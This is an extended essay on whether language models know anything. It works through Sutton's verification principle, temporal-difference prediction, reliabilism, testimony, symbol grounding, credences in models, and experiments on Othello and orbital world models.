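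Suppose a robot has a bumper that reads 1 on the step when it hits something and 0 on every other step. The policy is to keep driving forward, the discount is 0.9, and the sum ends at the collision. If the wall is three steps away, C₁ and C₂ are 0 and C₃ is 1, so the correct value is 0.9², or 0.81. The value is 0.9 at two steps and 1 at one step. The robot can therefore express "there is a wall just ahead" as a number and test it by driving.

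The robot could wait for the collision and then correct all its earlier predictions. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, corrects them along the way. After each step the program computes an error,

δ = C₁ + γv(o′) − v(o),

where o′ is the new observation. Say that a half-trained robot predicts 0.5 at three steps from the wall and 0.8 at two. It drives one step and hits nothing. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the first prediction was too low. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises it by a tenth of the error, to 0.522.

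No person labelled anything in this example, which is what Sutton wanted. But the program compared the 0.5 with the robot's own later prediction, as a stand-in for an observed outcome. An outcome arrives only at the wall, when the bumper reads 1 and the error is 1 minus the last prediction. Over many approaches, the effect of that observation spreads back to predictions made further away. In a larger system, the program adjusts the weights that produce the predictions. It keeps a fading record of which inputs were recently active, so that one error can correct several earlier steps.

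### A more accurate prediction that predicts nothing

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) found a case where more accurate predictions were not better knowledge. This is a problem for the research programme that treats knowledge as prediction, which they thought promising.

Two general value functions learned to predict the angle of a robot arm's elbow motor, using data from a person controlling the arm during a manipulation task. Both had a discount of 0.99, which looks about 2.5 seconds ahead, and learned by temporal differences with the same settings. They differed only in how they turned observations into inputs. One prediction just followed the elbow angle, while the other rose and fell before the angle did.

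To score the predictions, Kearney and Pilarski compared each one with the discounted sum of the signal that came after it. The prediction that tracked the elbow had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. An engineer who chose by error alone would therefore keep it and discard the only prediction that gave any warning of a movement. Its error was probably smaller because an elbow tends to stay near its present angle, so repeating the current reading is a good guess most of the time, while a system that anticipates movements adds error whenever it gets their timing or size wrong.

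Kearney and Pilarski also argue that accuracy could not be enough even in principle. A function that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right, so its accuracy has to be measured over a longer period or a range of situations. Nobody can test every situation, and no fact about the world determines which ones to include. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man drives through a district full of fake barns that are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable if we count all the barns he has looked at, but not if we count only the ones in this district.

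Someone who thinks accuracy is enough could reply that the researchers measured the wrong kind, since the anticipating prediction might have scored better if they had counted only the half-second before each movement. That seems fair, so the elbow data count against one measure of error, not against accuracy in general. But a person who knew what the predictions were for would have to choose that half-second, and Sutton wanted systems that could manage without such a person.

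In later work, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski showed that the wrong choice can spoil whatever a system learns next. They put an agent in a square room in the video game Minecraft, where it could see 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and sense whether it was touching something. The agent's basic task was to predict whether it would feel a wall if it reached out. It also made two predictions that built on this one, about whether it could touch a wall if it turned left and if it turned right.

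One version of the touch prediction used the pixels. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could not distinguish one place from another and predicted a wall only while the agent was already touching one. The second version built up less error over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 trials, but the predictions that relied on it failed badly. As the agent walked up to a wall, the system predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and it kept predicting a wall on the left while the agent was turning away from one.

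The error measure is part of the explanation, because it estimates how close a prediction is to the best its own inputs allow. A prediction with almost no inputs has little room to improve, so it can score well and still be useless. The researchers could see what had gone wrong because the room was simple enough for them to work out where the walls were, but the agent could not. The researchers found a better signal inside the learning process by combining the size of each learned weight with how far its step size had shrunk. This signal separated the useful touch prediction from the useless one without outside information.

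So a system can check its predictions against its own experience, as Sutton recommended, and still keep the wrong ones. It needs a good test, and in these experiments people discovered that the first test was bad.

### Where checking has to stop

The engineering claim still holds, though the test has to be chosen carefully. The philosophical claim faces more serious objections, some of them old. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s made verifiability the criterion of meaning, and exempted only statements that are true by definition. Critics replied that the criterion is meaningless by its own standard, since it does not seem true by definition and no observation would verify it. Rudolf Carnap could answer that it was a proposal about how to use language, not a statement of fact. That avoids the contradiction but leaves others free to reject the proposal.

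Sutton's principle is about knowledge, not meaning, and as an engineering claim it can itself be verified. People can build systems with and without self-checks and see which ones stay correct as they grow. The history of chess programs is evidence of that kind. But if the principle is that nobody knows anything they cannot verify for themselves, then nobody knows the principle unless they can verify it, and it's hard to think of an experience that would verify it.

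The strict view also leads to a regress. The robot checks its chair detector by sitting down, and it uses a pressure sensor to tell whether it has succeeded. If it cannot check the sensor, then on the strict view it doesn't know that it is sitting, and it has learned nothing about chairs from the test. It could check the sensor against a camera, but then it would have to check the camera. The checks either go on forever, go in a circle, or end with something that works although the robot has not verified it.

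Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief, called reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to show that the process is reliable, or even to have thought about it. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows the dog is there, although she could not say anything useful about how reliable eyesight is.

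The best-known objection comes from Laurence BonJour. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Many people feel that Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. Ernest Sosa responded by distinguishing animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also needs some grasp of one's own reliability. The child has animal knowledge of the dog. Sutton's self-checking robot is on its way to reflective knowledge, which is well worth having, but it would be odd to say that the child knows nothing without it.

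Reliability is not enough for knowledge either. Kearney and Pilarski mention people with blindsight, who do better than chance on some visual tasks but do not believe their own answers. Their answers carry information about what is in front of them, but they would not say they know it is there.

For a reliabilist, whether a language model knows something depends on whether the process behind its answer is reliable, not on whether the model can check the answer. As with the barns, that process can be described more or less narrowly: as answering questions, answering questions about birds, or answering misleadingly worded questions about birds. The same model may be reliable at some of these and poor at others, so a reliabilist has to say which one produced a given answer.

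### Knowledge from other people

People learn most of what they know from others. They know when they were born from their parents or a birth certificate, and few have checked for themselves that Antarctica exists. If knowledge required personal verification, almost none of this would count as knowledge.

In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a schoolteacher with strong religious convictions does not believe in evolution but thinks she ought to teach the scientific consensus. After careful reading, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know it, but the teacher doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that what matters is the reliability of what a speaker says, and that a speaker can give others knowledge she lacks herself.

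This case shows that people might learn things from a language model that knows nothing, so useful answers do not prove that the model has knowledge. It also shows that a learner can know something without being able to check it, since no child in the class has examined a fossil.

Sutton could reply that the teacher read a book, which drew on published research, which began with people who dug up bones and measured them. Testimony can pass knowledge through many people, but somebody must first have acquired it by other means. This is a good reply, and most philosophers of testimony would accept some version of it. But it supports a verification requirement only for the community as a whole, not for each knower, and the requirement on each knower is the one that would count against a language model.

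The chain from the facts to a language model is fairly sound for a statement like "Birds have wings". People looked at birds and wrote about them, and developers trained the model on what they wrote. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models in roughly this way, saying they come close to reliabilism by passing on information that is justified elsewhere.

Other outputs have no such chain. *The Polite Liar* (2025) contrasts "The capital of France is Paris" with "Your package arrives Tuesday", produced by a model without access to the tracking data. Many people have established that Paris is the French capital. Nobody has given the model any information about the package, so even if it does arrive on Tuesday, the sentence was a lucky guess. Both sentences can be equally fluent and confident, so it is hard for a reader to tell which kind they have been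 given. The reader also cannot infer the model's reliability about packages from its reliability about capitals.

Some philosophers doubt that a model gives testimony at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, which Almotahari treats as a form of respect that creates a duty to return it. Almotahari holds that people owe language models no such respect, and concludes that models cannot be showing any and are not making assertions.

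An opponent can point out that airport passengers learn of a gate change whether a person or a computer announces it, so the speaker's attitude seems to make no difference to what the passengers know. Almotahari does not deny that people can learn from machines. He suggests that a language model may be like a reliable clock, from which people read information, rather than like a person who gives their word. The comparison suits Sutton's engineering claim rather well, because a clock can be useful without knowing the time, but people have to set it and notice when it stops.

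### Five definitions and one answer

Whether the model itself knows anything depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed five definitions from philosophy and adapted them to language models. If a model answers yes when asked whether birds have wings, whether it knows this depends on which definition is used.

| What knowledge requires | Could the model's answer meet it? |
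|---|---|
| A true belief | Yes, if the model has beliefs and its answer is stable: it should survive rewording and fit with related answers, such as that sparrows have wings |
| A true belief with a justification | Yes, if a reliable source is justification enough; doubtful, if the model must be able to defend or check the belief |
| A basic mental state of knowing, which is not a combination of belief and other things | One answer cannot show this; the evidence would have to come from inside the model |
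| A true belief that arises from intellectual virtue, such as care or honesty | Only if a dependable ability counts as a virtue; if virtue needs good motives, probably not |
| An ability to make correct predictions about the subject | Yes, if the model's other predictions about birds also come out right |

Sutton's principle resembles the demand for justification, read strictly to mean that a believer must be able to check the belief. It is also close to the definition in terms of virtue, because a conscientious thinker checks things. The other three definitions don't mention checking. The last one sounds like Sutton's slogan, but he means predicting what an agent will sense, and a model that has only read about birds has never sensed one.

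The first two definitions and the virtue definition also assume that the model has beliefs, which is a separate question. If the model has no beliefs, its answer can still be true and useful, but it can count as knowledge only for the reader.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. The survey can show what people mean by the word, but not whether a model meets any definition. They also found that language model researchers use "knowledge" inconsistently and often in ways that don't match philosophers' definitions, so two researchers may agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows that birds have wings.

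### What philosophers have said about models since

The sceptics mostly do not rely on verification. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) holds that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. But the paper says the idea of having beliefs at least makes sense for a whole dialogue system with a model inside it.

In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson compare models to tools such as maps and abacuses. A map does not know the way home, and an abacus is not good at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also argue that prediction alone cannot amount to knowledge of the world. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow, then red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside is causing the pattern, or what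 would change it. Goddu and colleagues think people learn about causes by acting and seeing what their actions bring about.

This argument counts against the claim that "to know is to predict experience" as well as against language models, at least if prediction means guessing the next item in a series. Sutton can answer that a general value function includes a policy, so it predicts what will happen *if the agent behaves in a certain way*. That is much closer to knowing what would change the lights. A base model doesn't practice predicting the effects of its own behavior in pretraining, because its outputs don't affect the text that follows.

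The comparison with maps is weaker because it assumes that language models are relevantly like maps, which is what the two sides disagree about. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) accuse sceptics of a simple fallacy, moving from "this system predicts text" to "this system *just* predicts text". They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic can repair the argument by adding that text prediction explains everything the system does, but Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. They also defend the view that models have beliefs and have evidence that justifies them, so that a lack of justification is no reason to deny them knowledge. Exposing the fallacy doesn't by itself establish that view, because there may be other, good reasons for saying that models know nothing.

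Others look for a kind of knowledge that fits models better. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, examine whether models have justified true beliefs and, if not, whether another form of knowledge suits them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes tacit knowledge, which Martin Davies developed as a notion in 1990. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down in it, as in Cyc. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match. A system with tacit knowledge falls between these, because it contains no written rule but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

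Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When they asked the altered model about walking to the tower, it mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. A single structure inside the model seems to have guided many different answers, which is more than conformity. Budding calls such evidence convincing but preliminary, and she acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge.

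The experiment gives them a reason to, because the altered structure worked just as well when its content was false, and nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Budding's account may explain how a model stores content and uses it across many answers. To call that content knowledge, we would also need to say what it is about and what makes it true.

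## What makes a next-word prediction right, and is it about anything beyond text?

Calling a language model's stored content "knowledge" requires saying what that content is about and what makes it true. Pretraining is a good place to start because it scores every prediction the model makes.

### What the training loss rewards

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the usual formula for the pretraining loss, known as the cross-entropy loss:

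L = −Σ p(i) log q(i).

The sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, and q(i) is the probability the network gives token i. The target p(i) is 1 for the token that comes next in the document and 0 for every other token, so the other terms are zero and the loss is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

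A target of 1 seems to push the network towards certainty, and it would if the same words always continued in the same way. Suppose that after "Tomorrow in Edmonton it will", 70% of documents go on with "rain" and 30% with "stay", as in "stay dry". Nothing earlier in the text tells the network which kind of document it has. If it gives "rain" the probability q and "stay" the rest, its average loss is

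−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is about 0.611 nats at q = 0.7 and about 0.795 at q = 0.4. A near-certain prediction of q = 0.99 does worse, averaging 1.389 nats, because the network loses almost nothing on most documents but 4.6 nats on each of the others.

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so the loss is lowest there. The same steps give q = p for any frequency p in place of 0.7, and the result extends to a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who thinks "rain" will follow with probability p minimises their expected loss by stating p.

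Suppose it rains on only 40% of the days these documents describe. Their writers may predict rain too often because they would rather give a false alarm than miss a shower. The same probabilities can be scored against what the documents say or whether it rained.

| Probability stated for "rain" | Average loss against the documents (70% say "rain") | Average loss against the weather (rain on 40% of days) |
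|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.795 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.865 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 2.767 |

The pretraining program computes losses only against the documents. If a network moved its prediction from 0.7 to 0.4, it would become a better weather forecaster, but training would push it back to 0.7. Sutton's blanket statement that language models have no ground truth is therefore wrong about pretraining, which has an exact ground truth about what the documents say.

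### Imitation as reinforcement learning

Patel tried to narrow the gap between this kind of training and the kind Sutton favours by arguing that imitation learning is reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game of chess. In pretraining, on Patel's account, an episode is one token long. The network guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

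The comparison is exact if the network's action is to output a probability for every possible token and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real one. The average reward is then the average loss with the sign reversed, so both kinds of training have the same best answer, 0.7 for "rain". The comparison fails if the action is to name a single token and the reward is 1 for a match. Always naming "rain" would then give an average reward of 0.7, while naming "rain" 70% of the time and "stay" 30% of the time would give 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Training would teach the network to name "rain" every time, and its output would no longer reflect the documents that say something else.

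Sutton objects that the next token is something to say rather than the world's response. This objection does not depend on how one defines the reward. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was itself a goal, Sutton answered that predicting tokens doesn't change the world, because the system has no influence on the tokens it predicts.

Sutton is right that pretraining does not teach a network the consequences of its own actions, since the document stays the same whatever the network predicts. But a weather forecaster has no influence on the rain either and can still check a forecast against it, and Sutton counts predicting something and then seeing what happens as the simplest case of ground truth. His description of tokens as actions fits a finished model, whose chosen tokens become its reply. In pretraining, someone else has already written the token that the network is predicting,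 so the token is an outcome.

A next-word prediction is checked against something a person wrote. Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But what people say is also something that happens, and the rest of the world influences it. If people write "rain" more often when rain is coming, a network might have to learn something about rain to predict their words.

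### The argument from the causes of text

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known argument of this sort in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought that a system trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

Yudkowsky argued that text can be harder to predict than to write. One of his examples is a list of numbers, each the product of two primes, with the two primes written after it. Someone writing such a list can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A network that processes the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. With much larger primes, factoring becomes practically impossible, though multiplying is still easy. Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT model to manage it.

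Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to reports of events. Scientists copy the numbers in a paper's results section from their data, but a network predicting those numbers from the description of the experiment would need some idea of how such experiments turn out. He credited the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with a short version of the argument, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causes of which the text is a shadow.

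A network could in principle memorise the text and ignore its causes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why training might not favour this. There are far more ways to describe states of the world than there are states. A wet Saturday in Edmonton might appear in print as a rain gauge reading, a cancelled football match or a complaint about a wedding. A network could store all these patterns separately, but keeping track of whether the day was wet and using that to predict them all takes up much less of its limited capacity.

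The argument works best for recorded measurements. Suppose the preceding lines show that a document is the Edmonton airport's rainfall log, and that it rains there on 40% of days. If the gauge works, the next word is "rain" 40% of the time. The loss is now lowest when the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.4, which is also the correct figure for the weather. If the log also gives the air pressure, a network can reduce its loss further by learning how pressure and rain go together. The program still scores the network against a document, but the words in this document depend on the weather.

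The argument is much weaker where people share an error. Suppose the gauge misses light showers and every newspaper copies its log. One network represents the log as accurate, while another represents both the showers and the fault in the gauge. If both give every token the same probability, they have the same loss, even though only one is right about the weather. Their losses could differ only on text that depends on the missed showers, such as a diary that mentions wet pavements. Gelman and his colleagues asked that some possible data depend on which hypothesis is true. Here the data are text, so a network can learn a fact only if people would have written something different had the fact been different. Pietsch accepts a condition like this when he writes that causal structure in text represents the world "if the training corpora are adequately chosen".

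A network that can recognise human errors may still be right to predict them. Yudkowsky pointed out that training rewards GPT models for predicting human mistakes, which is different from being prone to them. He compared the predictor to an actress who plays a mistake-prone character and correctly guesses which mistakes that character would make. Similarly, a network could represent a fact correctly, represent the writer as mistaken about it, and give a false sentence a high probability. Its prediction of the text would be right, but the probability would be a poor guide to what the network represents about the world.

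Yudkowsky's argument is about what perfect prediction would require, and real networks are not perfect predictors. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that what a loss function favours in principle is a very poor guide to what a trained system will do. Another saw no reason to think networks of realistic size could ever predict so well. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation cannot take a system beyond its sources. That defence is reasonable, but it means only experiments can show how much a given model has learned about the causes of its text.

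### Whether a text predictor refers to anything

The discussion so far has assumed that a state inside a network can be about the weather, which some critics deny. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to more strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

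Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument about language models in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers them itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a question concerned objects it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

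Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with castaways who may never notice the switch. The octopus has still never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, and its messages seem to mean something only because the castaways read them as English.

If a language model is like the octopus, Sutton's conclusion follows without an argument about checking. On this view, the network that gives "rain" 70% when it rains on 40% of the days hasn't misjudged the weather, because nothing in it is about the weather. A prior has to be about something that can be true or false, and the network's probabilities would meet that requirement only as predictions of tokens.

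#### Reference through a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that a model's inputs are words with a history of use, not bare shapes. According to Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they hold that a word refers to something because of links between that thing and a whole community's use of the word. A speaker need not have seen the thing or be able to recognise it.

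The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued for a similar view with the example of Giuseppe Peano. Many people know Peano only as the man who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, though Richard Dedekind found them first. When these people say that Peano discovered the axioms, they are saying something false about Peano rather than something true about Dedekind, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano, whatever they believe about him. Rhee reports that Koch (2025) applies Kripke's account to the names in text that language models produce.

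On this account, "rain" in a model's output refers to rain because the people who wrote the training text used the word to refer to rain. The octopus's signals may refer to coconuts for the same reason. This kind of reference is enough to make a model's sentence "It rained in Edmonton on 3 October" true or false.

The history of a model's words is not enough to give the model a view about rain. A program that strings English words together at random also produces words with a history, and sometimes a true sentence, but nobody would say that it has priors. Kripke also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything.

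Rhee accepts the appeal to history but thinks it leaves out what happens inside the model. A model that uses "Paris" well has to distinguish the French capital from the town in Texas, and the history of the word doesn't explain how it does so. Rhee looks for the explanation in the numerical patterns that training creates, and concludes that a model's reference is at most derived from human dealings with the world.

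#### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. This account draws on the idea of function in the philosophy of biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A state can fail to perform its function, which allows it to misrepresent the world. For example, some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and such a cell misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

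Language models get the information they need about the world from text. People see rain and write about it, so what they write varies with the weather. This gives a model only an indirect connection to rain, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have only heard or read about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to show that training also gives states the right function. When developers reward factual accuracy, training strengthens internal states that help the model give accurate answers. Those states help because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. If such a model gives a false answer, it has misrepresented the world, even if the answer was a likely continuation of the text. The model can make many mistakes and still have states with this function. However, human raters can only reward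 what looks accurate to them, so errors they share with the training text may survive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining, whose immediate function is to predict tokens. They think it might be enough in narrow areas with strict rules. In transcripts of a board game, for example, the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal, so a network that tracks the position can predict the next move better. They still called this part of their case tentative when they looked back at the paper after its 2026 journal publication. It is therefore unclear how their account applies to a base model's predictions about Edmonton.

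A commenter on that retrospective objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding. The thermometer helps their case because it shows that something can be right or wrong about the world without understanding it. A thermometer that reads 12 degrees in a room at 20 degrees is wrong about the room.

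The comparison with uranium is easier to challenge. People who learn about uranium from a book can understand the new word through words they already know from experience, such as "heavy" and "metal". A model trained only on text has no such words, so it is in the same position as the learner with the Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference. Their conditions for representation do not require direct contact, so they can accept this difference and keep their conclusion. A critic who thinks some direct contact is necessary will reject those conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

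#### Would experience solve the problem?

Sutton wants systems to learn from a stream of sensation and action. A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière suggests that such a stream would not supply the missing connection between words and the world. In it, a device records everything that people sense and do over a lifetime, and a network learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect the word "rain" with the look and feel of rain. But the look and feel of rain would also reach the network only as signals, and we can ask what makes those signals about rain, just as we can ask what makes the word about rain.

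Sutton could object that this network only processes other people's recordings and never acts. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, found a related gap in systems that do act. They used Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to examine general value functions, which predict signals in an agent's own experience. In one example, a walker sees smoke, connects it with fire and concludes that people are camping in the forest. To get from fire to people, the walker has to apply the general idea of a campfire to this particular case. A lightning strike could have produced the same smoke.

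A general value function can predict that a robot is about to hit a wall. But it combines all the agent's experience of similar situations into one expected value, so it can't represent that this is the same wall the robot hit 100 steps earlier. Kearney and Oxton conclude that predictions have no meaning on their own. They still think predictions of experience are a promising foundation, and suggest building models that relate many predictions to one another.

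The grounding problem is hard to use against language models alone, because we also have to explain why the states of a system that predicts its sensor readings are about walls, for example, and not just about the readings. If the answer is that learning preserved those states because they carried information about walls, a similar answer is available for a language model, though its evidence about walls comes through other people.

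### Do language models have degrees of belief?

A state can represent rain without being a belief that it will rain, and a prior is a degree of belief, or credence. Researchers often report that a model is, say, 75% confident of some claim. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists generally mean such reports literally, as descriptions of a state like a person's degree of belief. They consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual tests may not detect them, in which case the published figures could be mostly false.

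Keeling and Street support the literal reading by pointing out that scientists attribute to models confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about which token comes next. Many of these scientists also want models to be honest about their confidence. They worry that a model could give well-calibrated figures simply by imitating a well-calibrated person, a worry that makes sense only if the model's real confidence could differ from the figures.

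Keeling and Street don't use models' reports about themselves as evidence that they have credences, since a system trained to mimic human language would talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as describing the layout of a place they have explored through text commands, though learned patterns in language might also explain this.

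Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. Researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. The probes do better than chance, so the activity must carry information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this does not show that the states are beliefs, because a probe could also succeed by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth. That seems far-fetched for a language model. Their better objection is that a state can distinguish true from false without coming in degrees.

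Their doubts about the tests are more detailed. Researchers measure a model's credence in three main ways: they ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or take the probability of the token "Yes".

A single reported figure is unreliable because a program picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and another run might produce a different figure. Counting many answers deals with this, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, T. The network produces a score x for each token, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to e^(x/T). If "Yes" has 70% and "No" has 30% at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has about 84% at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. The model's weights don't change with the temperature, so any credence stored in them shouldn't either. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature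 from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from all tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the counts should match a credence.

Taking the probability of "Yes" avoids the lottery, but a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, not in a word. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives 50% to "Yes", 10% to "Sure", 15% to "No", 12% to "Probably" and 13% to irrelevant words. Its credence is 50% if only "Yes" counts, 60% if synonyms count too, and 80% (60/75) if we compare only the words for yes with the words for no.

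The last method leaves out "Probably", although that word also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of answering "Probably" with a 60% chance of answering yes. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers without changing the proposition. This is unsurprising, because the training loss rewards a base model for matching how often each word follows a particular wording, so two ways of asking the same thing can have different best answers.

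More recent work has looked for behaviour that a belief would explain. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats belief as a quantity that should respond to evidence, and compares a model's confidence after relevant evidence with its confidence after irrelevant evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from a model's outputs, which they interpret as a degree of belief, and ask whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts.

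For example, suppose a model is asked about the weather in Edmonton on 3 October through separate questions about umbrellas, wet pavements and whether a match went ahead. If the model has nothing like a belief about rain, its answers may not fit together, and no single number will predict them well. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. They also find that more capable models are generally easier to predict in this way.

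This result partly addresses Keeling and Street's doubts about the tests, because a number that predicts responses to new prompts can't merely reflect one choice of words. It is weaker evidence on whether models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, as states that cause the behaviour. Economists often use degrees of belief to summarise people's choices without any claim about what goes on in their heads, and one could read Smolin and Wilder's number in the same way.

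A number that passes this test can still be wrong about the weather. Suppose the documents said "rain" 70% of the time, so a model answers every question about those October days as if the chance of rain were 70%. An observer could predict its answers very well from that number, but the airport's gauge would show rain on only 40% of the days.

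## How well do systems trained on text predict the world?

Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A network that merely repeats its sources' mistaken forecasts of rain would fit his description. Researchers have tested whether real networks are like this by scoring their predictions against board positions, planetary forces, program outputs and the news.

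Only a base model has learned from text prediction alone. Nearly all systems people use have also had post-training, so a good forecast from one may come as much from human ratings or rewards as from text.

### Networks that learned from moves and orbits

The most tightly controlled experiments use no ordinary language. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The records listed only the squares played, and the network was never given the board or the rules. Its predicted moves were nearly always legal. The researchers could use probes to read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a flipped disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The network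 had no post-training, so sequence prediction alone had produced something like a model of the game.

But a network can represent the board without using it to learn anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by measuring a network's inductive bias, or how it tends to generalize from only a few examples.

In their simplest case, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end on square 2. The researchers give every square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 sequences marked with the label of their final square. Then they have it label new sequences, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that learns the labels based only on the final square should give those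 two sequences the same label every time, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The score therefore depends on which sequences the network treats alike, not on how many labels it gets right.

Vafa and colleagues tested several designs, including the transformer, which most language models use, and scored them from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). A transformer trained to predict steps always gave a legal step as its top prediction, but it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for the same network without that training.

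The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. This is roughly what training on next moves should produce, since it rewards a network for tracking the board only as far as the board affects the moves.

#### Kepler without Newton

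Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. The transformer predicted these positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems outside its training data, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

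The researchers then trained the model further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were inaccurate. A program that searched for formulas to fit them found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of these laws did not involve distance. The task was feasible, because the same search recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities.

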